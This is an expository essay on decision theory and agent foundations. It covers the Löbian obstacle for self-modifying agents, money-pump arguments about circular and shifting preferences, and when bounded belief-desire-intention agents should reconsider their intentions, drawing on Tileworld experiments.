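Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is reasoning about a mind whose exact outputs one can't predict. The web page *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, whose programmers ran it against Garry Kasparov without knowing what moves it would make. They knew how it searched through possible games, and concluded from this that it would try to win and be good at it. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a post about a workshop on the subject, suggests that every bounded agent has to reason this way about itself, since otherwise it would have to work out all its later choices before making the first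 one.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) examines an agent that requires a proof before it departs from a safe default action, such as doing nothing. A clever component that the agent doesn't fully trust, called the suggester, proposes an action together with a formal proof, in some theory T, that the action has at least as high an expected utility as the default. The agent checks the proof, takes the action if the proof is valid, and otherwise takes the default.

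We can see from outside that this design is safe. The agent either takes the default or does something that T has proved to be at least as good, and we believe what T proves. Now the agent considers replacing itself with a version that has a better suggester. It can't list the new version's choices, so it tries to repeat our argument:

1. The new version will depart from its default only if it finds a proof in T that the action is at least as good.
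2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So the new version will do at least as well as its default.

The agent can establish step 1 by reading the new version's program. Step 2 is the difficulty, because the agent itself reasons in T. If T proved that all its theorems are true, it would also prove that 0 = 1 is not a theorem, and therefore that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this strength can't prove its own consistency.

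By Löb's theorem, a theory T can trust its own proofs of a statement φ only if it already proves φ. Formally, if T proves □φ → φ, where □φ means "T proves φ", then T proves φ.

1. Gödel's methods give a sentence ψ that T can prove equivalent to □ψ → φ.
2. If T proves ψ, it also proves □ψ → φ. It can check its own proof of ψ, which gives it □ψ, so it proves φ. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
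3. Together with the supposition, this means that T proves □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ.
4. T has now proved ψ, so it can prove □ψ, and from these it proves φ.

Suppose an agent considers the claim "draining the marsh is at least as good as doing nothing". If it trusts its own proof system about this claim, it can prove the claim, however terrible draining the marsh would be. If it doesn't trust the system, it can't justify replacing itself with even an obviously safe version. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem, called the Löbian obstacle, in 2013.

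The Löbian obstacle makes an agent decline changes that any onlooker could see were harmless. It differs from the more familiar limit that no program can decide, for every possible modification, whether it is an improvement. An agent could handle that limit by declining any change it can't assess. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses both problems.

### The agent that always waits

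Fallenstein and Soares show that too much self-trust causes trouble even outside formal logic. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed eventually and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice again. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a good argument that the button will get pressed anyway, so waiting is fine. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses it.

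In the procrastination paradox, an agent keeps putting off pressing a button because it proves that its successor will press it, so the button is never pressed. An agent that reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, avoids this mistake. It can't assume that its successor's proofs are true, so it presses the button itself. But the same limitation also prevents the agent from safely rewriting itself, so a solution has to allow safe rewrites without bringing back the procrastination.

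*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that recent progress in AI has come from statistical learning, whereas these agents depend on logical proof. Fallenstein and Soares agree that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they consider it a natural tool for reasoning about a successor's program. They also point out that the button argument requires only enough trust in the successor. Paul Christiano and colleagues developed a system that uses probabilities instead of proofs, but it has almost the same paradox.

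Limited computing power doesn't remove the obstacle either. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a version of Löb's theorem for programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length. One such program cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. When it plays a copy of itself and the length limit is high enough, both find a proof and cooperate. The theorem is useful in this case because the self-fulfilling belief, that the other program will cooperate, is a good one.

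### Partial solutions

The simplest remedy uses a series of theories. T₀ is ZFC, and each later theory adds the axiom that everything provable in the previous one is true. An agent that reasons in T₇ can approve a successor that reasons in T₆, which can approve one that reasons in T₅. After seven rewrites the agent reaches T₀ and has to stop.

Benja Fallenstein found an infinite series of theories that prove only true statements. Each proves that the next is correct about claims that something holds at every future time, provided that a computer can check it for any finite period. "The marsh never dries out" is such a claim, but "someone eventually presses the button" isn't, because no finite wait could refute it. Fallenstein and Soares show that comparisons of discounted utility are also claims of this kind, under some conditions on how the utilities are computed, so the agent can approve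 rewrites indefinitely.

But no theory in the series can prove that everything it proves is true, so an agent still can't rely on an exact copy of itself. In the workshop post's example, an agent that is short of memory proves a difficult result and writes it in a notebook. When it reads the note a week later, it can conclude that it once proved the result, but not that the result is true. The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested letting the agent act on "I have proved that I have proved φ" as if it had proved φ, without adding φ to its beliefs, so that it can use what it wrote in the notebook.

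It doesn't help an agent that sees a copy of itself settle a hard decision and wants to save time by making the same choice. The agent knows that the copy had some proof of safety, but not how many layers of "I have proved" surround it. A commenter on the post argued that the agent shouldn't copy the decision, since someone could then make the agent do anything by telling it that it was about to do so. The post now specifies that the copy reached its decision independently.

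Weaver's idea also appears in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). In its easier cases, the second agent can think but not act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its program it may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) weakens the logic instead. Its agents have true knowledge but don't always know whether they know something, and Löb's theorem doesn't follow from the logic's rules.

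In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) replace proofs with expected utility because Stuart Armstrong had observed that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning. They say an agent trusts its later self if, given the chance, it wouldn't prefer to modify that self. A property "tiles" if this trust preserves it over time.

Ordinary agents can fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying has an expected value of (100 − 10)/2 = $45. After heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an agent that updates its beliefs will refuse, even though before the flip it would have wanted to modify itself to pay.

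Demski and colleagues use updateless decision theory, which judges each action from the standpoint of the agent's initial beliefs. In one version, the agent chooses its whole policy at once, and they prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if the world responds only to its behaviour. But a bounded agent can't choose its whole policy in advance.

Another version chooses one action at a time, and they prove the same result for it under stronger assumptions. Each modification may change only one of the agent's responses. The agent must also estimate the value of its best later action as accurately as if it already knew which action that was. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that it almost breaks the rule that an agent shouldn't have to predict its successor. They hope to do better with a modified form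 of logical induction, but so far they have only conjectures.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* replaces complete certification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. This is more realistic but risky. In the pump robot example, the pump stopped even though Version 1 came within 0.01 of the best possible plan.

Another approach keeps one part of the agent fixed. A comment on Demski's post *Seeking Collaborators* suggests leaving the top level of the learning algorithm unchanged while the system below it becomes very capable. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes that every self-modification carry a proof, which would make it possible to prove properties of the whole system. Combining the two ideas seems most practical for a bounded agent, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and people can inspect a small checker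 from outside.

Someone still has to write the goal down in a form the checker can use. The 2026 survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* warns that constraints verified for one version may fail after a revision. It calls for standards that people can test independently of the rule under revision, and for a way to tell authorised changes in human goals from unauthorised drift. A fixed checker doesn't distinguish the two, so if its statement of the goal is mistaken, it will reject the correction as well as the drift.

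## Does changing its preferences make an agent exploitable?

Guarding an agent's goal against every change is worthwhile only if a shifting goal does real harm. One traditional argument that it does is that traders could drain the money of an agent whose preferences shift, because it would keep paying to undo its earlier purchases. Philosophers call an agent that loses money this way a money pump. They first used the idea against agents whose preferences never change, where the argument is much stronger.

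### Preferences that go round in a circle

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with an example from 1955. A university dean has three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate holds A. He prefers C to A because it pays a lot more, B to C because it carries more prestige for slightly less money, and A to B for the same reason. He pays the dean $20 for each of three trades, from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A. He now has his original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

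No utility function fits these preferences, since C would need a higher number than A, A a higher number than B, and B a higher number than C. The candidate makes a second mistake by never looking ahead. A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that the standard argument relies on an agent that treats each choice as its last. Gustafsson agrees that this version of the argument is unconvincing. A candidate who knows about all three offers can use backward induction, predicting his last choice first and working back from there.

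Suppose only the third exchange costs money. He would accept it, because he prefers A less $20 to B. Accepting the second exchange would therefore leave him with A less $20, and he would rather keep C. So he accepts the first exchange, refuses the second, and leaves with C, having paid nothing.

Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz found a scheme that also works on someone who looks ahead. The dean asks for $20 at the start to let the candidate keep contract A with no further offers. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer to exchange A for B, and if he refuses that too, to exchange A for C. The candidate would accept C at the last offer, so at the second offer he is choosing between B and C, and he would take B. At the start, then, he is choosing between A less $20 and B, and he pays the $20. He could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. A longer version of the scheme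 costs him over a million dollars.

The candidate knows everything the dean knows, and his preferences are the same from start to finish. That leaves only the circle to blame.

### A pump that runs from Monday to Tuesday

Now suppose an agent's preferences are consistent on any given day. On Monday it prefers A to B, and on Tuesday it prefers B to A. On either day it will pay 1 to swap what it has for what it prefers. It starts with B, pays 1 for A on Monday, and pays 1 to get B back on Tuesday. It ends with B again, but is 2 poorer.

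If the agent foresees Tuesday's trade, it refuses Monday's. Accepting would leave it with B and 2 less money, while refusing leaves it with B and all its money, because it won't want to swap on Tuesday. Its Monday preference for A makes no difference, since neither choice leaves it with A.

This reasoning assumes that on Monday the agent cares only about what it ends up with. If it wants to have A for Monday night, 2 may be a fair price for that. Similarly, the woman who moves between flats with the seasons isn't necessarily exploitable.

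Partial foresight is often enough. Suppose A is worth 4 more than B by Monday's preferences, and the agent thinks there is a probability p that its preference will reverse on Tuesday. If it swaps on Monday and the reversal doesn't come, it gains 4 − 1 = 3. If the reversal comes, it swaps back and loses 2. The expected gain is

3(1 − p) − 2p = 3 − 5p

so it should swap only if p is below 60 per cent. The agent doesn't need to know what will change its mind. It only needs a rough idea of how often such preferences last.

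### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

An agent that expects its preferences to change can plan in three well-known ways. A naive chooser picks the plan it likes best now and takes the first step, without asking whether it will carry out the rest. A sophisticated chooser predicts its later choices and picks the best plan among those it will actually follow. The economist Robert Strotz proposed this in 1955, and Peter Hammond compared it with naive choice in 1976. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and keeps to it, even at a step it wouldn't take if it hadn't adopted the plan. Edward McClennen defended this approach in 1990.

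Hammond's example is a potential addict who can abstain from a drug or try it. If she tries it, she can then stop or become addicted. At present she ranks trying it once and stopping first (with a utility of, say, 10), abstaining second (6) and addiction last (0). She knows that after trying the drug she will prefer addiction to stopping.

| Way of choosing | What she does | Outcome | Present utility |
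|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Tries the drug, meaning to stop, then carries on | Addiction | 0 |
| Sophisticated | Sees that she wouldn't stop, so never starts | Abstaining | 6 |
| Resolute | Tries the drug and stops as planned | Trying once | 10 |

*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) gives a milder case, in which someone plans to stream one episode of a television show during a coffee break but wants another after watching it.

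The naive chooser gets the outcome she now likes least, and a dealer can profit from her both before and after her preferences change. She will pay up to 4 for the first dose because she expects to stop there, but she will then want more and pay for it. In the Monday and Tuesday case, a naive agent plans to buy A and keep it, so it loses 2, just like an agent that never looks ahead.

The sophisticated chooser is safe from this dealer, but she has to settle for 6 when 10 was physically possible. She might even give up an option that she would prefer both before and after the change. Hammond's example doesn't need to rank abstaining after she has tried the drug, because abstaining is no longer possible then. But if it came last in her later ranking, both rankings would place trying the drug once and then stopping above abstaining. She would still have to abstain, because she can't trust herself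 to stop.

When abstaining prevents a change in preferences, one could object that an agent who abstains never acquires the later ranking, so nobody is left to complain. But some changes will come whatever the agent does. Suppose an agent holds A on Monday and values it at 10 more than B. It knows that on Tuesday it will prefer B and pay a trader 1 to swap, which by its Monday preferences would be a loss of 11. The trader offers to lock A in a box for the week for 5, and a sophisticated agent accepts. It could have kept both A and the 5 by turning down the box on Monday and the swap on Tuesday, an outcome that its Monday and Tuesday preferences both rank higher.

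As in the dean's opening offer, the agent pays to prevent a later choice of its own. So foresight stops the simple money pump, but an agent that foresees a change in its preferences can still pay for something it already had.

The abstainer only misses a benefit, though, and *Money-Pump Arguments* doesn't count this as a sign of irrationality, because even an agent with faultless preferences sometimes has to miss one. Suppose a trader adds a dollar each time the agent agrees to continue and lets it stop whenever it likes, but takes everything back and charges a fee if it never stops. Whenever the agent stops, it could have had another dollar by continuing once more. The buyer of the box, by contrast, pays for what it could have kept, which is what Gustafsson means by exploitation.

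### Why keep to the plan?

A resolute agent would refuse the box and then Tuesday's swap. It does best by Monday's standard, but on Tuesday it needs a reason to turn down a trade it wants. *Money-Pump Arguments* examines six accounts of resolute choice and finds none of them a good answer to money pumps.

On the simplest account, the agent follows its plan against its own preference. Gustafsson replies that this would be irrational, because the agent's preferences already include everything it cares about. A defender can say that Hammond's potential addict does better by following a plan to try the drug once and then stop than by never making the plan, since trying once is better than abstaining. That is a good reason for her to adopt the plan, but after the first dose she can no longer abstain. She can only stop or continue, and she prefers to continue.

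This reply is even stronger against someone whose preferences have changed than against the candidate with circular preferences. The candidate already preferred C to A when he planned to refuse C, so his plan and his temptation come from the same preferences. Hammond's potential addict starts to prefer addiction only after she has made her plan, and she may then no longer want what the plan was meant to achieve.

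In two other accounts, adopting the plan removes the temptation to depart from it, either by making departure impossible or by changing the agent's later preferences so that it wants to follow through. Gustafsson points out that either would be an option that the original problem didn't include, and that it may cost something. If a treatment guaranteed that the potential addict would stop after one dose, she would pay up to 4 for it and abstain if it cost more, just as a sophisticated chooser would.

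She might also simply care about keeping to her plans. One account treats this as a second-order preference for steadfastness, which overrides her other preferences. Gustafsson thinks anything with so much influence belongs among her ordinary preferences. Another account treats it as an ordinary preference, so that "stopping as planned" and "stopping" count as different outcomes. He finds this preference irrational, because merely having made a plan gives her no reason to follow it. But he admits this restricts what an agent may care about, which purely formal decision theory doesn't do. Someone who values keeping promises to herself breaks none of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

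(The sixth account tells the agent to follow its plan unless it prefers not to, which helps only if its preferences are incomplete.)

An agent may be resolute if it values its plans, but the standard theory doesn't require it to be. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) similarly concludes that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but that rationality doesn't require resoluteness, because rationality applies to each action separately and not to the whole series.

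### One person over time, or two people who disagree

Gustafsson holds the agent's preferences constant in each of his examples, and writes that there seems to be nothing irrational about revising them. Some critics had objected that the candidate could escape the dean by changing his mind. Gustafsson answers that if the candidate has to give up his circular preferences to escape, the argument against them has succeeded. This is a good answer, but it means that his arguments count only against preferences an agent has all at once, not against changing from one set to another over time.

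Extending these arguments to preferences that change over time would also mean extending a premise they share. The premise is that if some possible situation would force an agent with certain preferences to act irrationally, those preferences are irrational even if the situation never arises. This answers a common complaint, reported by Christensen (1996), that no clever bookies know a person's exact degrees of belief and can force her to bet. But applied to changes of preference, the premise would forbid far too much. A trader with a box to sell can exploit almost any foreseen change of preference between two things that people can exchange. The premise would then make it irrational to foresee one's recovery from an addiction, since the addicted self might pay to prevent it.

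David Christensen had made the basic point about beliefs in 1991 by comparing one person at two times with two people who disagree. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and Ben thinks there is a 40 per cent chance. A bookmaker sells Ann a ticket for 70 cents that pays her $1 if it rains. He buys the same kind of ticket from Ben for 40 cents. If it rains, he collects $1 from Ben and hands it to Ann, and if it doesn't, neither ticket pays. Either way he keeps 30 cents. Nobody would conclude from this that Ann or Ben is irrational, or that they have to agree about the weather.

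If Ann and Ben are replaced by one person whose opinion falls from 70 to 40 per cent overnight, the bookmaker makes the same bets and the same profit. On Christensen's view, the sure loss shows only that the two opinions differ, not that a person's opinions at different times have to fit together as her opinions at one time do.

One objection is that Ann and Ben have separate money, while the agent has the same money on Monday and Tuesday. But a married couple with a joint account would also lose 30 cents if they made these bets. They would benefit from talking before they bet, and could do so without agreeing about rain. Similarly, an agent that changes its preferences has reason to coordinate with its later self over money, because it wants money on both days.

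The philosopher Brian Hedden defended even circular preferences by comparing the stages of one person's life to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Both players can be rational despite this, and Hedden suggested that the same might be true of the stages of a life. Gustafsson replies that the dilemma arises only because the players want different things, whereas the candidate wants the same things at every stage and should be able to cooperate with himself. That seems right about the candidate. But an agent that has changed its preferences does want different things at different stages, so Gustafsson's reply does not rebut Hedden's defence in that case.

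A parallel debate about belief shows that treating every sure loss as proof of a mistake can lead to worse mistakes. Under the Reflection Principle, an agent's present probabilities should match the ones it expects to have later. A logical inductor satisfies this principle in the long run, and an agent that violates it is open to a sure loss. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that she will be fit to drive at midnight, but knows that after four glasses of wine she will put the chance at 80 per cent. A bookmaker buys a ticket from her now for 20 cents, which pays $1 if she is fit to drive at midnight, and sells it back to her at midnight for 80 cents. She loses 60 cents whether or not she is fit to drive. To satisfy the principle, she would have to become 80 per cent confident now, which would be a much worse mistake. Similarly, if Hammond's potential addict changed her present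 ranking to match the one she foresees, she would set out to become addicted.

*Diachronic Dutch book arguments* examines whether such cases should lead us to reject every argument from losses over time, including David Lewis's argument for the usual rule of updating on evidence. It rejects Rachael Briggs's test for separating good arguments from bad ones because the test's standard for coherence is too strict and it misjudges some cases of reasonable self-doubt. The philosopher Isaac Levi rejected all arguments from losses over time and held that only arguments about a single time are valid. *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006) disputes his view.

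Levi's position goes too far. An agent that foresees Tuesday's swap and still pays for Monday's is making a mistake, whichever day's preferences have authority. By both days' preferences, it would be better off having B and all its money. This criticism depends on the agent wanting something throughout. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* similarly limits its discussion to agents who remain accountable to some large, ongoing concerns that their choices serve badly. It says that if someone changes so thoroughly that no such concern survives, inconsistency over time may be inevitable.

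### Foreseen, unforeseen, chosen and induced changes

What we can infer about an agent from a loss depends on who could have foreseen the change in its preferences. If nobody could have foreseen the reversal on Tuesday, the agent that lost 2 was unlucky, like someone who buys a house a month before her employer moves to another city. If the trader knew about the reversal and the agent didn't, the agent was exploited, but Gustafsson points out that losing to someone who knows more need not be irrational. His arguments apply only to an agent that knows in advance which offers it will face.

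When an agent does foresee a change in its preferences, it can usually plan for it. A birdwatcher who expects a summer on the marsh to weaken her interest in rare species can wait until September to pay the deposit on an autumn boat trip. If she still wants to go, she has lost nothing by waiting, and if she doesn't, she has saved the deposit. She can do this without deciding whether the change would be an improvement.

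Avoiding exploitation is easier still when the agent chooses the change, because it controls the timing and can first finish the trades that depend on its old preferences. It may even benefit from the change, like the AI that gave itself a penalty for breaking promises so that Alice would cooperate with it.

In all these cases, exploitability is an objection to failing to plan for a goal revision, not to the revision itself. Planning has its own drawbacks, which can include paying for something the agent already had, as the agent with the box does. A utility maximiser that foresees a change will weigh these drawbacks along with the damage to its present goal. They give it another reason to avoid the change if it can, but only if a trader is in a position to charge it. An agent that expects no such trader, or that would gain more from the change than the trader could take, can't use the money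 pump as a reason to keep its present goal.

Preference changes are most dangerous when they are induced by someone who profits from them, because that person can repeat the money pump. A trader who waits for the agent to change its mind by chance earns 1 for each reversal but can't control when the next one comes. A trader who can reverse the preference with an advertisement earns 1 for each advertisement, and will keep advertising as long as each one costs less than 1. Once the agent notices the pattern, it can refuse to trade because it knows that today's preference won't last. But the trader can then offer to sell it a week without advertisements. An agent with a fixed utility function faces the same kind of threat from anyone who can damage what it values, like a shopkeeper who pays a gang not to burn down his shop. An agent whose preferences are easy to shift has one more thing to protect,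 so it has good reason to make them hard for outsiders to change, even if it is happy to change its goals for its own reasons.

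## When should a limited agent reconsider what it is pursuing?

An agent can keep its goals steady by not reopening the question of what to pursue. A limited agent has a good reason to do this even when no trader is trying to exploit it, because thinking takes time. A birdwatcher who compares every possible outing again at each road junction will have little time left to watch birds.

The philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory of planning on this observation in the 1980s. In his view, a limited agent settles on intentions, which are goals or plans that it does not reconsider at every step. Suppose the birdwatcher decides on Thursday to see the puffins on an island on Saturday. From then on she thinks about how to get there and ignores invitations to lunch in town. She can choose a ferry later, so she avoids working out details that may change. She can want to do both, but she can't sensibly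 intend both, because Bratman requires an agent's intentions to be consistent with one another and with its beliefs.

Roy's *Commitment-Based Decision Making for Bounded Agents* puts this narrowing into decision theory. The agent considers only options that give it at least a probability p of achieving what it intends. If the ferry gives the birdwatcher a 95 per cent chance of seeing puffins and a friend's small boat gives her 70 per cent, setting p at 90 per cent leaves only the ferry. Setting p at zero excludes nothing and makes her an ordinary utility maximiser again. Roy also lets the agent group options that achieve its intention in the same way. The birdwatcher can then choose between watching from the cliff and watching from the water without comparing every route to each.

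An agent that narrows its options can lose the best one. Narrowing also breaks the continuity axiom, so the usual theorem no longer guarantees a utility function for the choices that remain. Roy shows that the theorem still holds if every excluded option has an equally good one among those the agent keeps, in which case the agent loses nothing by narrowing. Otherwise, it gives up some quality for an easier decision.

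Intentions therefore need to be stable but not permanent. If the birdwatcher reconsiders too often, she wastes the effort her plan was meant to save, but if she never reconsiders, she will wait on the quay for a cancelled ferry.

### The belief-desire-intention loop

Computer scientists turned Bratman's theory into a design for artificial agents. In such an agent, as Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe it, beliefs hold its information, desires hold its motivation, and intentions hold the results of its deliberation. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, set out a standard version of the loop that the agent runs:

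1. Observe the world and update beliefs.
2. Decide whether to reconsider the current intentions. If not, go to step 5.
3. List the options, given current beliefs and intentions, and choose which ones to intend.
4. Make a new plan if the old one no longer suits the beliefs and intentions.
5. Carry out the next action in the plan and return to step 1.

Most of the difficulty is in deciding whether to reconsider. Reconsidering is worthwhile only if it changes the agent's intentions, and the agent can't be sure whether it will until it has reconsidered.

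*Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines commitment by the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. The most committed agent, which they call fanatical, keeps a goal until it believes the goal has been achieved or is impossible. A less committed agent can also drop a goal when the reason for it no longer holds. If the birdwatcher wants to see puffins only to complete her list, she can cancel the trip when she finds an old photograph that proves she has already seen one.

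The computer scientist Munindar Singh objects that an agent may fail forever at something it still believes possible. Leask reports this in *GROVE*, a doctoral thesis on revising intentions, as an argument against Cohen and Levesque's assumption that a competent agent eventually believes it has succeeded. The birdwatcher could visit the island every Saturday for thirty years without seeing a puffin, and none of the three conditions would let her drop the goal.

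The conditions also don't determine how often the agent should check them. Looking up the ferry timetable takes a minute, but working out whether a ten-year plan is still possible may take weeks.

### Bold and cautious agents

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated world for testing such questions. A robot moves around a grid and scores points by pushing tiles into holes that appear and disappear. Pollack and Ringuette expected that the best way for the robot to reason would depend on its environment.

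Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a variant of this world to compare degrees of commitment. A bold agent finished its whole plan before reconsidering, a cautious agent reconsidered at every step, and a third reconsidered after a fixed number of steps. They varied how fast the world changed and how much time planning took. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents did better when it changed very fast. Agents that immediately gave up an impossible target usually beat those that carried on. The most effective strategy was to reconsider in response to particular changes in the world.

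Schut and Wooldridge later ran similar experiments in a simplified Tileworld, where the agent only has to reach a hole to score 10 points. The grid is 20 cells wide, and the agent can move diagonally. A new hole appears every 60 to 240 time steps and lasts for 240 to 960. They varied dynamism, the number of steps the world takes for each of the agent's, from 1 to 80 and let planning take 0, 1, 2 or 4 steps, with 25 trials of 15,000 steps each. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the highest score it could have achieved.

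When planning took no time, the bold agent did better up to a dynamism of about 28, and the cautious agent did better above that. An average hole lasts 600 of the world's steps. At a dynamism of 28, that is about 21 moves, slightly more than the agent needs to cross the grid. In a faster world, a distant hole will often vanish before a bold agent arrives.

The cautious agent's lower score in slow worlds is harder to explain, since replanning took no time. Schut and Wooldridge appeal to the intuition that an agent should stick to its plan when little is changing, but this doesn't explain how reconsidering lowered the score.

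When planning took four steps, the cautious agent suffered most. It planned before every move, so it spent about four-fifths of its time planning.

### Estimating the value of deliberation

Both agents follow a policy that their designer chose in advance. Schut and Wooldridge wanted an agent that could choose for itself when to deliberate. They adapted a method by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treat deliberation as one more action with a value of its own:

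value of deliberating = expected improvement in the next action − cost of the time spent

The agent deliberates if this is positive. Otherwise it takes its default action, which here is the next step of its current plan.

Suppose the birdwatcher's trip is worth 10 to her. She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that half an hour with the maps would turn up an outing worth 16, and otherwise she would keep her plan. The expected improvement is 0.2 × (16 − 10) = 1.2. She should get out the maps if she values the half hour at 1, but leave for the ferry if she values it at 2.

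In the Tileworld, a shorter distance to a hole counts as higher utility. The agent knows how far it is from its intended hole, but it has to estimate what deliberating would find. It divides its average distance from all the cells on the grid by the number of holes that have probably appeared since it last deliberated. It keeps going if

distance to the intended hole < average distance / new holes

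and otherwise it deliberates.

Suppose the agent sets out for a hole 10 moves away, and its average distance from the cells stays at about 9. A new hole appears every 150 world steps on average, which is every three of the agent's moves at a dynamism of 50 and every two at 75.

| Moves made | Distance left | Estimate at dynamism 50 | Estimate at dynamism 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 27 | 18 |
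| 2 | 8 | 13.5 | 9 |
| 3 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 6.8 | – |
| 5 | 5 | 5.4 | – |

At a dynamism of 50, the estimate stays above the distance left, so the agent completes the trip. At 75, the estimate falls below the distance left after three moves, and the agent stops to reconsider.

When planning took no time, this adaptive agent beat both the bold and the cautious agent however fast the world changed. When planning took four steps, it was about as effective as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. It became less committed to its plans as the world changed faster.

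The agent also became less committed as planning got slower, which is surprising because slower planning makes reconsideration take longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change in the world while the agent plans, so it benefits from replanning sooner. But their Tileworld rule also leaves out the time that the next round of planning will take, which the general formula includes, and counts the holes that appeared while the agent was planning.

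The philosopher Fabrizio Cariani doubts that the two quantities in the rule are good estimates of utility, since they ignore how much each hole is worth and how close the new ones are. The division is also crude, because for an agent at the centre of the grid, the nearest of four randomly placed holes is on average about 60 per cent as far away as a single random hole, not 25 per cent as the rule assumes. The agent therefore overestimates what it would find. Its success despite this suggests that even a rough estimate can improve on a fixed policy, at least in a world this simple. The agent's designers also gave it the rates at which holes appear and disappear, and those rates never changed.

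### Deciding whether to decide

Estimating the value of deliberation takes time. An agent could first work out whether the estimate is worth making, but that takes time too, and so on without end. A limited agent has to stop at some point and act on a rule without justifying it at the time.

Russell and Wefald stop the regress with two simplifying assumptions. The agent looks only at single steps of deliberation and picks the one with the highest immediate benefit. It also values each step as if it had to act right afterwards. Schut and Wooldridge simplify further by giving their agent only one kind of deliberation to consider.

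These assumptions can make an agent miss a useful line of thought that takes more than one step. Suppose the birdwatcher's planned trip is worth 10, and a more remote island would be worth 20 if the boat is running and the hostel has a bed, but 0 otherwise. She gives each condition an independent 40 per cent chance, and each phone call to check one lowers her utility by 0.5. A single call can't change her mind, because even if she learns that the boat is running, the island is worth only 0.4 × 20 = 8. On the single-step assumption, each call is worth −0.5, so she makes neither. But there is a 16 per cent chance that both answers are yes and she gains 10 by switching, so making both calls has an expected benefit of 1.6, minus at most 1 for the calls themselves.

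Another way to stop the regress is to do the difficult calculation beforehand. In later work that Leask describes, Schut and colleagues computed a reconsideration policy before the agent started, so it only had to look up whether to deliberate. As with Russell and Subramanian's bounded-optimal programs, the agent need not justify the policy while running. Bratman similarly argues that people mostly reconsider, or don't, out of habit. On his account, doing either in a particular case is reasonable if it comes from a habit that serves them well overall.

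A 1988 design by Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack builds such habits into the agent. A filter discards options that conflict with the agent's plans, and an override lets some of them through for deliberation. The override has to take less computation than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate every time. Cariani points out that the override must therefore be an imperfect guide to what deliberation would conclude, since a simpler test that always predicted the outcome would make deliberation unnecessary.

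In Pollack and Ringuette's version, a new hole passes the filter if it is worth more than the intended one by some margin v. Suppose the agent is heading for a 5-point hole and a 7-point hole appears. If v is 1, the agent reconsiders, and if v is 3, it ignores the new hole. Cariani objects that this works only when points are what matter. An agent that has 99 points and wants to reach 100 as soon as possible should notice a 1-point hole beside it, but the filter rejects it.

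He proposes that the override compare options on each feature the agent can check with little computation, such as points and distance, with a separate threshold for each. If a new option beats the current plan by more than the threshold on any one feature, the agent deliberates. The nearby 1-point hole could then trigger deliberation because it is close. I think this is a sensible design, but the more features the agent checks, the more often some new option will beat its plan on one of them. Somebody has to set the thresholds high enough to prevent constant interruptions, and the best setting will depend on how fast the world changes.

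### Goals that wait their turn

Cohen and Levesque's agent drops an impossible goal, which may be a mistake if the goal becomes possible again. *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change* (Khan and Lespérance, 2010) lets the agent keep such goals in reserve. Its agent has a list of possibly conflicting goals in strict order of priority. At each step, the agent starts with all the futures it considers possible and works down the list. If some of the remaining futures satisfy the next goal, it makes that goal active and keeps only those futures. Otherwise, it marks the goal inactive and moves on.

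In their example, an agent wants to be rich, to get a PhD and to be happy, in that order. She believes a PhD is incompatible with being rich and with being happy. Then she goes bankrupt, and being rich becomes impossible.

| Goal, by priority | Before bankruptcy | After bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Be rich | Active | Inactive (impossible) |
| Get a PhD | Inactive (conflicts with being rich) | Active |
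| Be happy | Active | Inactive (conflicts with the PhD) |

The PhD becomes active again because she never deleted it from her list of goals. Happiness becomes inactive even though she hasn't achieved it, given it up or found it impossible. Khan and Lespérance acknowledge that this makes their agent less committed than Bratman's. It recomputes the best set of goals at every step, which they admit could waste resources. They would like a later version to reconsider only under specific conditions.

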